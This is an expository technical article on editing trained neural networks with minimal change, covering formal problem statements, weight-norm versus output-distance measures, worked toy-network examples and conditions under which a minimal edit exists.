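# Editing a trained model to satisfy a specification with the smallest possible change

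## The editing problem and how it is stated

Model editing changes what a trained machine-learning model does on some inputs without training it again. It is used when someone finds a fault after training. For example, a network meant to keep aircraft apart may advise a sharp turn where its rules call for a weak one, or a language model may still name the previous prime minister. Researchers who verify neural networks, i.e. prove mathematically that a network behaves as required, call this repair, while those who work on language models call it model editing or knowledge editing. Both groups want to remove the fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. One way to make this goal precise is to pick, from all models without the fault, the one closest to the original, which makes editing a constrained optimization problem.

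### Models, parameters and specifications

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, which may encode an image, a sensor reading or a text, and computes another list of numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the results, adds a number called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Most work on exact edits assumes this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases of all layers, stacked into one vector θ, are the model's parameters. Training is the search for a θ that makes the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier has one output per label and chooses the label with the highest output.

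Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and all its biases are zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₂ − h₁

The input (3, 4) gives h = (0, 2) and y = (−2, 2), so the network outputs label 2. Suppose label 1 is the right answer. Which of the eight weights should change, and by how much?

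The requirement needs a form that a computer can check. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) define a specification as a set of properties, each of which pairs a set of inputs with a set of acceptable outputs. The network satisfies a property if every input in the set produces an acceptable output, and any input that doesn't is a counterexample. Each property also has a satisfaction function, whose value is zero or more exactly when the output is acceptable. In the toy case, the input set contains only the point (3, 4), the acceptable outputs are those with y₁ ≥ y₂, and the satisfaction function is y₁ − y₂, which currently equals −4. Real specifications often cover infinitely many inputs. For example, one property of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a proposed implementation of 45 networks,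 requires the network to advise a weak turn or none over a range of sensor readings.

Write θ₀ for the original parameters and θ for the edited ones. The editing problem is then:

minimize the distance between θ and θ₀, subject to: the model with parameters θ satisfies the specification.

A solution is a minimal edit. The template also applies to models other than neural networks, such as Markov chains, whose adjustable numbers are transition probabilities.

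### Three published forms

Verification normally fixes the network and searches for an input that breaks a rule, whereas Goldberger and colleagues fix the inputs and search for a network. Their first definition, the modification problem, starts from a network N, a finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a predicate Q on the labels of those inputs. The task is to find a network N′ whose labels satisfy Q and whose distance from N is at most some δ > 0. The second definition defines this distance as a norm of the list of weight differences. Both networks must have the same number of layers and of units in each layer, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Goldberger and colleagues use two norms, L₁ (the sum of the absolute changes) and L∞ (the largest absolute change). The third definition drops δ, and the task is to find the N′ that satisfies Q at the smallest distance from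 N.

A procedure that decides whether an edit exists within a given δ can also be used to find the smallest edit size, by binary search on δ. For the toy network under L∞, the search would find that an edit exists within 1 and within 0.5, but not within 0.25, then that one exists within 0.375, and so on towards the true minimum of 2/7. If the procedure never errs, the search finds the minimum up to a small tolerance.

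Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, replace the list of inputs with a region. Their definition takes an input polytope P and an output polytope Q (a polytope is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities) and looks for parameters that

minimize ‖θ − θ₀‖ subject to: N(x; θ) ∈ Q for every x ∈ P.

Local robustness is one example. P contains every input within a small distance ε of a given image, and Q contains every output in which the correct label scores highest, so the edited classifier must give the correct label for every input in P. This is difficult because it imposes infinitely many constraints. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, express the difficulty in logical form. Verification means determining whether a formula holds for all x, while repair means determining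 whether there exist weights such that the formula holds for all x.

Boetius and colleagues keep the constraint but allow a more general objective. They minimize J(θ), where J is any measure of performance, subject to a satisfaction function being non-negative on the whole input set. J can be the distance from the original parameters θ₀, which makes the problem a minimal edit. It can also be the training loss, in which case θ₀ does not appear in the problem and the best solution could be far from the original model.

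| | Inputs covered | Requirement | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | a finite list | the labels of the listed inputs satisfy Q | norm of the weight changes |
| Tao and Thakur | all points of a polytope P | every output lies in a polytope Q | norm of the parameter changes |
| Boetius and colleagues | any input set | the satisfaction function is at least 0 throughout | any performance measure J |

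The polytope problem is a special case of the general one, with distance as J. The finite problem mostly is too, but a predicate over all the labels at once can express joint conditions that a pair of an input set and an output set cannot, such as "these two inputs receive the same label".

### The choices behind every version

A statement of the problem has to specify which changes the edit may make, because this choice can affect how small the edit can be, as the toy network shows. If distance is measured in L∞ and only the four output weights may change, then only the two weights that leave h₂ have any effect on the input (3, 4), since h₁ = 0 there. Changing these weights by a and b gives outputs y₁ = 2(−1 + a) and y₂ = 2(1 + b), so y₁ ≥ y₂ requires a − b ≥ 2. The smallest such change is a = 1 and b = −1, at distance 1, which is the solution that Goldberger and colleagues give. If the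 first-layer weights may change instead, lowering both weights that feed h₂ by 2/7 brings h₂ to zero on this input. Both outputs are then zero, and the specification holds at distance 2/7. Allowing all eight weights to change does not reduce this distance further.

The two edits also affect other inputs differently. On the input (3, 1), the original network outputs (−4, 4) and so chooses label 2. After the first-layer edit it still chooses label 2, with scores of about −2.9 and 2.9. After the output-layer edit the scores are (1, −1), and no input now gives label 2 the higher score, although the edit was meant to correct only one input. The example exaggerates the problem because a network with two hidden units has few other ways to make the correction, but the problem statement does not rule out such an outcome.

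Both edits end in a tie because a minimal edit stops as soon as the specification holds, which is at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. If the specification were the strict inequality y₁ > y₂, no closest network would exist, because one could always move a little closer to the original and still satisfy it. Requiring a small margin, e.g. y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1, removes the problem.

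Published methods restrict the allowed changes, mostly to keep the computation manageable. Goldberger and colleagues edit one layer at a time, because changes in two successive layers multiply each other. Tao and Thakur can freeze everything except the last few layers, and Cohen and Stricman alter only a few weights. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides editors of language models into those that modify the parameters and those that preserve them, for example by storing corrections in a separate memory that the system consults when a relevant question comes in. Editors of the second kind can correct the output, but they do not fit the template, because their distance from θ₀ is always zero and there is nothing to minimize.

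The specification is also a choice, both in which inputs it covers and in how much it requires of the network on them. Goldberger and colleagues took a digit classifier with 100 watermarks, secret inputs on which the owner had trained the network to give unexpected labels, and looked for the nearest network that changed the label of each. They did not specify the new label, and in all 100 cases it was the one the original network had ranked second. When a specification leaves several outcomes open, minimization selects the option that needs the smallest change, which is harmless if any change of label will do but less so if a particular label was wanted. A specification can also protect existing behaviour. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, motivates repair by asking whether one can patch a network that failed certification without invalidating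 the rest of its safety case, which amounts to adding the properties that already hold as constraints.

The problem statement also needs a measure of distance between the original and edited networks. Verification researchers usually use a norm of the parameter change, but Cohen and Stricman judge closeness by how similar the two networks' decision boundaries are, and so by what the networks compute.

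### Hard constraint or penalty

The remaining choice concerns the force of the specification. In all three definitions above it is a hard constraint: a model that violates it slightly is no solution. The alternative moves the violation into the objective and minimizes

‖θ − θ₀‖² + λ · (violation)²

where λ sets the price of a violation. The softened problem suits gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains networks, and it returns some answer even when no model meets the specification. The cost is visible in the toy network. Let the output weights change, and measure the violation by y₂ − y₁. The best solution is then a = −b = 8λ/(1 + 8λ), which falls short of 1 for every finite λ. At λ = 1 the outputs are −2/9 and 2/9, so the network has moved eight ninths of the way and still chooses the wrong label. At λ = 100 the scores differ by about 0.005, and label 2 still wins. Penalizing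 the violation itself, without the square, does give the exact edit here once λ reaches 1. For a real network nobody knows the sufficient λ in advance, and gradient descent may stop somewhere else anyway. Tao and Thakur make the same complaint about training methods that add a property to the loss: they push the network towards the property and cannot guarantee it.

Work on language models uses both forms, and sometimes swaps the objective and the constraint. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) minimizes an edit loss, which is low when the model gives the new answers, while requiring that a measure of the model's loss on a reference set of other tasks change by at most a small tolerance ε. The paper prefers this constraint to a penalty partly because the reference examples far outnumber the edits, so gradient descent on the combined objective takes a lot of computation.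 Goldberger and colleagues' definition guarantees the correction but not that the collateral change will be small, whereas CrispEdit's formulation limits the collateral change and makes the correction as good as that limit allows. In practice the limit is approximate, because the method replaces the constraint with a quadratic estimate of it.

*ManiEdit* (2026) keeps the original formulation for a single weight matrix inside a language model. The matrix receives an input vector, the key, and the edit must shift its output for that key by an exact amount R while changing its outputs on ordinary keys as little as possible on average. *Moir* (2026) states the same problem for several keys at once. It relates MEMIT, an earlier editor that can write many facts at once, to this problem by turning MEMIT's penalty into a constraint. These hard constraints apply to a vector in the middle of the network,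 so whether the model then produces the right words must be tested separately.

### What "without retraining" excludes

Retraining runs the learning algorithm again, usually with the troublesome inputs added to the training data. Ikram and colleagues call retraining from scratch the cleanest way to absorb new information, but also the slowest and most expensive. Their own editor applies 3,000 edits in six minutes on one graphics processor, once it has computed some statistics. Goldberger and colleagues note that some users of a model cannot retrain it at all, and that the new network may differ greatly from the old one even on inputs that the old one handled well. Cohen and Stricman object that training bounds the average error on data like the training data, whereas a safety property has to hold for every input it covers.

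An edit is a change to an already trained model made without rerunning its learning algorithm. This definition separates editing from retraining fairly clearly, but less clearly from fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent from the original model θ₀ on a few new examples. Fine-tuning often stays near θ₀, but nothing forces it to. Adding a penalty on the distance from θ₀ gives the softened editing problem, with the two terms weighted by hand. Solving this problem does not guarantee that the specification holds or that no smaller change would have done as well.

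The use of gradients does not distinguish editing from fine-tuning either. Ikram and colleagues run gradient descent on the edit loss and remove from each step the directions that would hurt other capabilities. The editor in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) passes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient through small auxiliary networks trained to turn it into a more targeted change. Conversely, a method that solves Boetius and colleagues' problem with the training loss as J is training under a constraint. It therefore seems more useful to define a minimal edit by its result than by the procedure used to find it. Under that definition, a fine-tuning run that met the specification at the smallest possible distance from the original model would have found a minimal edit, though confirming this would require a proof.

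### Efficacy, locality and generalization

Language model researchers judge an edit by three properties, which Mitchell and colleagues explain with an example. A model trained in 2019 may answer "Theresa May" to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and an editor should change that answer to "Boris Johnson".

Efficacy, which they call reliability, means that the edited model gives the new answer to that exact question. Over many edits, it is the share of specified cases in which the model does so. Generalization (their "generality") means that the model also gives the new answer to related inputs outside the specification, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Locality means that it behaves as before on unrelated inputs, such as "What team does Messi play for?". Mitchell and colleagues measure locality with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the original and edited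 models assign identical probabilities to all possible answers and grows as the probabilities diverge. Yao and colleagues instead count how often the prediction stays the same. Their measure is coarser, since a model's top answer can stay the same even when its probability falls sharply. Scores are also hard to compare across the papers because Mitchell and colleagues average efficacy and generalization into one number, "edit success", while Yao and colleagues report them separately.

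An edit can achieve high efficacy and generalization but poor locality. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on CounterFact, a standard set of test facts. Efficacy reached 99.9% and generalization 97.5%, but locality was 1.0%, meaning that the model's answers changed on nearly all the test questions that the edits should not have affected.

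Of the three, only efficacy is a constraint in the formal problem, so any exact solution has an efficacy of 100% on the specified cases. The objective is meant to encourage locality. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely to alter behaviour on other inputs, which is plausible but not proven, and the toy network lost label 2 after a minimal edit. Mitchell and colleagues report, from earlier work, that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit even when the parameters may move only a limited distance, and that both locality and generalization suffer. Measuring distance in outputs instead of weights, or adding old behaviour to the specification, can strengthen locality, but only for the inputs that are included.

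The finite version does not require the edit to generalize. A region specification requires some generalization, provided a set of linear inequalities can describe the related inputs, as it can for sensor readings and small perturbations of an image. The paraphrases of a question do not form such a region, and nobody can list them all. Minimality may even work against generalization. If the distance counts changed outputs on ordinary questions, it also counts a corrected answer to "Who is the UK PM?" as a change. The smallest edit that meets the specification would then correct the answer to the listed question but leave the model naming Theresa May when the question is phrased differently.

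## How the distance between two models is measured

The editing problem is to find the closest model that meets the specification, so the solution depends on how distance is defined. Some researchers measure distance in the weights and others in the outputs. Weighted norms fall between the two, scaling each weight change by its estimated effect on the outputs. Which of two edits is smaller can depend on the measure, even for the eight-weight network in the previous section.

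### Norms of the weight change

The difference Δ = θ − θ₀ lists the weight changes. The usual measures of its size are L₂, the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L₀, which counts the weights that change. L₁, the total absolute change, and L∞, the largest absolute change, are also used.

Under L₁, changing one weight by 1 gives the same distance as changing a hundred weights by 0.01 each. Minimizing L₁ therefore puts the whole change where it most influences the specified output, and few weights move. Under L₂, the single change gives a distance of 1 but the hundred small changes give only 0.1, so minimizing L₂ spreads the edit over many weights, with larger changes to the more influential ones. L∞ measures only the largest change, so the hundred small changes give a distance of 0.01, and once one weight has moved, every other weight can move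 as far without increasing the distance. L₀ counts the changed weights, so moving a weight by 0.5 adds as much distance as moving it by 500. L₀ is hard to minimize because a program may have to try many combinations of weights, so people often minimize L₁ instead.

In the toy network, let only the first layer change. On the input (3, 4), the two hidden units receive

z₁ = −5 + 3a + 4b, z₂ = 2 + 3c + 4d

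before the ReLU. Here a and b are the changes to the weights into the first unit (originally 1 and −2), and c and d are the changes to the weights into the second (originally 2 and −1). Since y₁ − y₂ = 2(h₁ − h₂), the specification y₁ ≥ y₂ holds exactly when h₁ ≥ h₂. One way to achieve this is to switch off the second unit, which requires 3c + 4d ≤ −2. The other is to switch on the first unit and bring it level with the second, which requires 3a + 4b to exceed 5 and so costs more under every norm.

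The minimal edit therefore lowers 3c + 4d by 2 and leaves the first unit unchanged. Under L₁, it lowers only d, and the distance is 2/4. Under L₂, it lowers c and d in proportion to 3 and 4, and the distance is 2/√(3² + 4²). Under L∞, it lowers both weights by 2/(3 + 4), as in the previous section.

| Norm | Change to the two weights | Weights into the second unit afterwards | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
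| L₁ | (0, −0.5) | (2, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| L₂ | (−0.24, −0.32) | (1.76, −1.32) | 0.4 |
| L∞ | (−2/7, −2/7) | (12/7, −9/7) | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

In each case, z₂ is exactly zero, the first unit is already off, and both outputs are 0. The minimum L₀ distance is 1, and the L₁ edit achieves it.

The edits affect other inputs differently. On the input (1, −1.5), the original hidden values are 4 and 3.5, so the network outputs label 1. The L₁ edit raises the second value to 4.25, which changes the output to label 2, the opposite of the intended correction. The L₂ and L∞ edits raise the second value to about 3.74 and 3.64, so the output remains label 1.

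If y₁ must be strictly greater than y₂, switching off the second unit no longer suffices, because the first unit must have a positive value and 3a + 4b must exceed 5. Under L∞ this takes a change of more than 5/7. At exactly 5/7 the first unit's weights are (12/7, −9/7), z₁ is zero, and the outputs tie, so valid edits can approach this bound but not reach it. The corresponding bounds are 7/4 for L₁ and about 1.08 for L₂. With the margin of 0.1 suggested earlier, the minimum under L∞ is 5.05/7 ≈ 0.72. Ruling out ties makes the smallest edit two and a half times larger, which is a bigger difference than any between the norms in the table.

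Goldberger and colleagues compared L₁ and L∞ edits on a digit classifier with 1,500 weights in its output layer. To remove one watermark, the L₁ edit changed a single weight by about 35, while the L∞ edit changed almost all of them by at most 0.32. The classifier's accuracy was 97% before editing. Across 100 watermarks, each removed in a separate edit, accuracy averaged 94% after the L₁ edits but ranged from 56% to 97%, whereas after the L∞ edits it averaged 87% and stayed between 86% and 88%. Concentrating the change usually did less damage, but occasionally did much more when the chosen weight mattered for other digits. This network is small, with a single hidden layer, and I would not expect the ranking to carry over to others.

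For language models, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, fine-tuned on changed facts under an L∞ bound on the change in weights. Without the bound, the model forgot other facts, even when only one layer was trained. With the bound, training a single block of layers gave good accuracy on both changed and unchanged facts, as long as few facts were changed. Such a bound is easy to enforce by clamping every weight to within ε of its original value after each gradient step, as Meng and colleagues do in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

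The main argument for parameter norms is that computing one takes only the two sets of weights and no data. Choosing the bound is harder, because a value such as ε = 0.001 doesn't correspond to any particular change in behaviour. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, used a soft penalty for its fine-tuning baseline and found that the best strength depended heavily on the number of edits, because more edits need larger weight changes. It tuned the penalty for 10,000 edits by comparing results on test questions. In practice, then, people tend to use data to set the bound.

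### The same function at any distance

A more basic objection is that two networks can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function. The proof needs one fact about the ReLU: for every c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, which contributes u·ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. Multiply w and b by c, and divide u by c. The contribution becomes

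(u/c)·ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = (u/c)·c·ReLU(w·x + b) = u·ReLU(w·x + b).

This holds for every x, and the rest of the network hasn't changed, so the network computes the same function. But the incoming weights have moved by |c − 1|·‖w‖, which grows without limit as c grows (unless w is zero). In the toy network, scaling the second unit by c = 100 gives incoming weights (200, −100) and outgoing weights (−0.01, 0.01). The L∞ distance from the original is 198, even though the outputs are the same for every input.

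Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call parameter vectors that define the same function observationally equivalent. They used rescaling to argue against the claim that networks do well on new data when the loss is flat around their weights. Rescaling the weights can make the loss around them arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

Although a minimal edit would never take a pointless detour through rescaled weights, it still depends on the scaling that training happened to give the original network. If we divide the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function. But small changes to the unit's incoming weights now have ten times the effect, so a smaller edit can switch it on. Under L∞, the minimal first-layer edit for y₁ ≥ y₂ on (3, 4) now moves all four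 weights by 1/11 ≈ 0.09, to (21/110, −12/110) for the first unit and (21/11, −12/11) for the second. Once the outgoing weights multiply the first unit by 10, the two units cancel exactly. This edit is less than a third the size of the earlier one, but it makes the classifier useless because both outputs are zero on every input. The complete cancellation is specific to these weights, but the dependence on scaling is general.

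Rescaling also affects gradient methods. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks that compute the same function and differ only by a rescaling of their weights can compute very different functions after one step of gradient descent.

Normalizing each layer's weights before measuring would remove this ambiguity but not others. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one way to change a large network's parameters without changing its function. Another is to reorder the units within a layer together with their weights. In a standard transformer, the architecture of most language models, one can also multiply a layer's query matrix by a nonzero constant c and divide its key matrix by c, since only their product affects the output.

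### Small weight changes that alter many outputs

Small weight changes do limit the change in outputs to some extent. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if moving the parameters by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r on every input, then the average output difference between two networks is at most L times the L₂ distance between their parameters. A small enough edit is therefore harmless, but how small it must be depends on L, which can be very large and changes under rescaling.

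For example, scaling the toy network's second unit by c = 1/100 gives it incoming weights (0.02, −0.01) and outgoing weights (−100, 100). An edit of L∞ size 0.02 can then set both incoming weights to zero. This turns the unit off for all inputs, so label 2 no longer gets the higher score for any input.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) argue against parameter norms in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* because language models are so non-linear that a minimal weight change may give completely different outputs on many inputs. They also observe that the damage depends on how the output is chosen from the model's probabilities. A two-label classifier's probabilities can shift considerably without crossing 0.5, which leaves the label unchanged, whereas a slight shift in a text generator can reorder the candidate answers and change which one it produces.

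Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tested how closely the distance between two models' parameters corresponds to the distance between their functions. They saved an image classifier repeatedly during training and compared the L₂ distance between saved weights with the distance between outputs. The two distances from the starting point rose together, though their ratio changed during training. Between successive passes through the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so passes that moved the weights further tended to change the function less. The ratio stabilized only around when test error stopped improving. This is mildly encouraging for editing, which starts from a trained model, but the result comes from ordinary training steps, whereas a minimal edit is chosen to produce a large effect with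 a small change.

### Distances between outputs

The alternative is to compare what the models compute. Benjamin and colleagues define the squared distance between networks f and g as the expected squared difference of their outputs,

E‖f(x) − g(x)‖²,

where x follows some distribution of inputs. The average over a sample of inputs estimates it. In their experiments a few hundred examples gave an estimate accurate to within a few percent.

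Language models output probabilities, for which the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the edited model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)).

Suppose there are two possible answers and an edit lowers the probability of the more likely one from 0.9 to 0.6. That answer is still the more likely one, but the divergence between the original and edited models is about 0.23. Swapping the two models gives 0.31, so a definition has to state their order. De Cao and colleagues put the original model first and add up the divergences over a set of reference inputs. This order penalizes the edited model most for giving low probability to answers that were likely under the original.

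For models that write text, the sum over y includes every possible answer, which is too many to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead take a reference text and compare the two models' distributions for each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. De Cao and colleagues keep only the most likely answers that a search finds, and check a random sample of the reference inputs at each training step. These shortcuts make the distance practical to compute, but each evaluation still requires running the edited model on the reference inputs, which a parameter norm does not.

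Limiting the change in a model's outputs rather than its weights can preserve much more of its other behavior. De Cao and colleagues trained a second network to output the weight change for a requested edit, once with a limit on the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, and once with a limit on the L₂ norm of the weight change. On a fact-checking model, both versions made about 99% of the requested corrections. The KL version kept 98% of the model's other predictions, while the L₂ version kept 45%, less than the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. On question answering, they kept 99% and 47%. The L₂ version did better on paraphrases of the edited fact, with 99% against 83% in fact-checking, but I think this mostly reflects indiscriminate change, since it also changed more than half of the unrelated answers.

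This comparison is weaker evidence against parameter norms than it looks. In the same experiments, fine-tuning all layers under Zhu and colleagues' L∞ bound kept 94% of the fact-checking model's other predictions. Fine-tuning only the first layer with no bound kept 99%, though it corrected few paraphrases. The poor result therefore came from one learned editor with an L₂ limit. The KL version also had an advantage because its training limited what the test measured, on data from the same task.

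### Weighted norms

A weighted norm keeps the convenience of a formula in the weights and uses data to decide how much each change should cost. The simplest version looks at one layer. If the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix and the edit adds D to that matrix, then the layer's output changes by Dx. Let C = E[xxᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, whose entries are the average products of pairs of input coordinates (editing papers often call it the covariance, although they don't subtract the mean). The mean squared change in the layer's output is then

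E‖Dx‖² = E[tr(Dx xᵀDᵀ)] = tr(D C Dᵀ),

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is exact for changes of any size. Once a program has computed C from reference text, it can price any edit of the layer without running the model again, and for a single layer the cheapest edit even has a closed formula, which a later section derives. If C is the identity matrix, the weighted norm reduces to the squared L₂ norm. An ordinary L₂ edit thus amounts to assuming that all input coordinates are equally large and unrelated.

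What tr(D C Dᵀ) measures is the output of one layer, and later layers may ignore part of a change or amplify it. Curvature-weighted norms take this into account. Near the original weights, the change in the model's loss on a reference set is approximately

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. If training has reached a minimum, g is zero and the quadratic term is left. Ikram and colleagues, whose editor CrispEdit limits this kind of distance, point out that developers rarely train language models that far. They therefore replace the loss difference with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the loss change that is linear in the outputs. The quadratic term then contains the Gauss–Newton matrix, built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.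 For the usual loss of a language model, the cross-entropy, this Bregman divergence is exactly the KL divergence from the original model to the edited one, and the matrix is the Fisher information matrix F. So

KL(original‖edited) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

and the Fisher-weighted norm is a local approximation to the output distance that De Cao and colleagues use.

F has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting that Benjamin and colleagues used for comparison, keeps only the diagonal and penalizes Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)². Ikram and colleagues use K-FAC, which approximately factors each layer's matrix into a matrix A for the layer's inputs and a matrix G for the gradients at its outputs. The squared norm is then tr(DᵀG D A). When A = C and G is the identity, this is the covariance-weighted norm, as *Moir* explains. Ikram and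 colleagues also prove that an edit has zero curvature-weighted size if it leaves a layer's outputs unchanged on all reference inputs. The converse is false because a layer's output can change without affecting the model's answer. Requiring unchanged layer outputs therefore rules out some harmless edits.

Curvature weighting largely fixes the rescaling problem for small edits. Dinh and colleagues' formulas show that rescaling a unit changes the entries of H by the inverse factors, so the same functional edit, expressed in the new weights, keeps the same weighted distance. The fix can fail for larger changes. For example, if a single unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and an input of 1 is rescaled by c = 2, its weights become 2 and ½. The output is still 1, but the linear approximation behind the Gauss–Newton norm predicts a change of 1 − ½ = ½.

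*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation, mostly on changes to a model's internal activations rather than its weights. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured KL divergence after a small change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.000. The predictions got worse as the changes grew. In 30 edits of single facts in GPT-2, an older language model, Euclidean steps disturbed the probabilities of other tokens about ten times as much as Fisher-weighted steps that raised the new answer by the same amount.

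Picozzi reports two fine-tuning results that concern weights directly. In a model with 410 million parameters, Fisher-weighted updates caused 60 to 250 times less unintended change than Adam, a standard training algorithm. In a smaller model, the advantage fell to a factor of about 1.6 against a tuned version of Adam with an explicit KL penalty. The model sizes differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the benefit seems to come from taking outputs into account at all. Both results come from one single-author preprint.

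### Which inputs count

Every measure that looks at outputs requires a choice of reference inputs. Consider two sets of four inputs for the toy network: (±2, ±1), where the first coordinate is larger, and (±1, ±2), where the second is. Their matrices C are diagonal, with entries 4 and 1 for the first set and 1 and 4 for the second. Pricing the three edits from the earlier table by the mean squared change in what the second unit receives gives:

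| Edit | Inputs (±2, ±1) | Inputs (±1, ±2) |
|---|---|---|
| smallest in L₁ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| smallest in L₂ | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| smallest in L∞ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| smallest for these inputs | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The L₁ edit is the best of the three norm-based edits on the first set and the worst on the second. The edit that minimizes the weighted norm also depends on the data. It puts most of the change on the weight whose input is usually small, so it shifts from (−0.08, −0.44) for the first set to (−0.46, −0.15) for the second.

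Changes along a direction that never occurs in the reference inputs add nothing to the distance. If x₂ had been 0 in every reference input, changing the weight on x₂ by any amount would have produced a distance of zero. A distance of zero therefore means only that the models agree on the reference set.

*Moir* documents this failure in language models. Editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which blocks changes that would affect a layer's outputs on reference text, usually estimate C from Wikipedia. Wikipedia has little text that resembles worked mathematics or code, so the edits can disturb the directions that those tasks use. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the language model Qwen3-8B solved 10.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test when C came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when C came from text the model had generated from random starting tokens. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to another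 model, OLMo-2, the GSM8K score was 35.2% with Wikipedia and 48.5% with a sample of the model's actual pretraining data, though using the pretraining data made the edits modestly worse. More Wikipedia text would presumably not have closed the gap, because Benjamin and colleagues' few hundred examples are already enough to estimate an average over a given distribution, but they don't help if the distribution is the wrong one.

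For some models, the right inputs for the comparison are easy to identify. A collision-avoidance network takes a handful of sensor readings with known ranges, and its designers can sample all of them. Choosing inputs is harder for a general-purpose language model, because users may ask it anything and its developer often won't publish the training data. Text generated by the model can be used instead of the training data. Generating it took about two hours per model in *Moir*'s experiments, but a rare but important use may hardly appear in it.

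A method can also combine the two families. *HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) corrects scientific prediction models by minimizing the error on new measurements plus two penalties, one on the squared size of the weight change and one on the squared change in predictions at reference inputs. The reference inputs need no labels because the original model's predictions serve as the targets. The weight penalty also limits weight changes that leave predictions at the reference inputs unchanged, for which the output penalty is zero. It measures changes relative to a scale taken from the original weights, which may reduce the dependence on how training scaled each layer. Combining the penalties means choosing two strengths instead of one, and Li and colleagues select among candidate settings by testing the edited model on measurements held out from the fit.

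## When an edit exists and how hard it is to find

A search for the smallest edit can fail because no model satisfies the specification, because many models satisfy it but none is closest to the original, or because the program doesn't find a minimal edit that exists. These cases can look alike to the person running the program, but their remedies differ. Correcting the specification or letting more weights change may fix the first, adding a margin may fix the second, and a better solver may fix the third.

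### Specifications that no allowed model satisfies

A specification can contradict itself. If one property requires y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 on some region and another requires y₂ ≥ y₁ + 0.1 on an overlapping region, no function satisfies both. When the regions and the sets of acceptable outputs are polytopes, one linear program (which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints) can check whether two regions share a point, and a second can check whether their sets of acceptable outputs share one.

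A specification can be consistent even though no model the edit can produce satisfies it. The toy network has no biases, so doubling an input doubles both outputs. No choice of its eight weights can therefore give label 1 on (3, 4) and label 2 on (6, 8). A network with biases could give both labels. Some specifications cannot be satisfied by any ReLU network. For example, an output of at most 0 for all x ≤ 0 and at least 1 for all x > 0 requires a jump at x = 0, but ReLU networks compute continuous functions.

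Boetius and colleagues ran an experiment that separates cases where no repair exists from cases where the solver fails to find one. They repaired linear regression models from database indexes, with a specification that bounded the error. A linear model's worst violation always lies at one end of the input interval, so two constraints per property replace infinitely many. Quadratic programming then finds the best repaired model whenever one exists. With an error bound of 100, this method succeeded on 72% of the models (including some that needed no repair). Two earlier repair programs, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, succeeded on 58% and 30%. So 28% of the models had no repair, while SpecRepair missed a further 14% and Ouroboros 42%. The Ouroboros results alone would not have shown which of its failures were repairable. Loosening the error bound to 150 raised the three success rates to 97%, 94%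 and 77%, so most of the impossible cases were due to the strict error bound.

### When a closest model exists

Suppose that some allowed model at distance r from the original satisfies the specification. Any closer solution lies in the ball ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r, so we can ignore everything outside it. Suppose also that the set of solutions is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The part of this set inside the ball is then closed, bounded and non-empty. The distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ is continuous, so it attains a minimum there. A minimal edit therefore exists, although it may not be unique.

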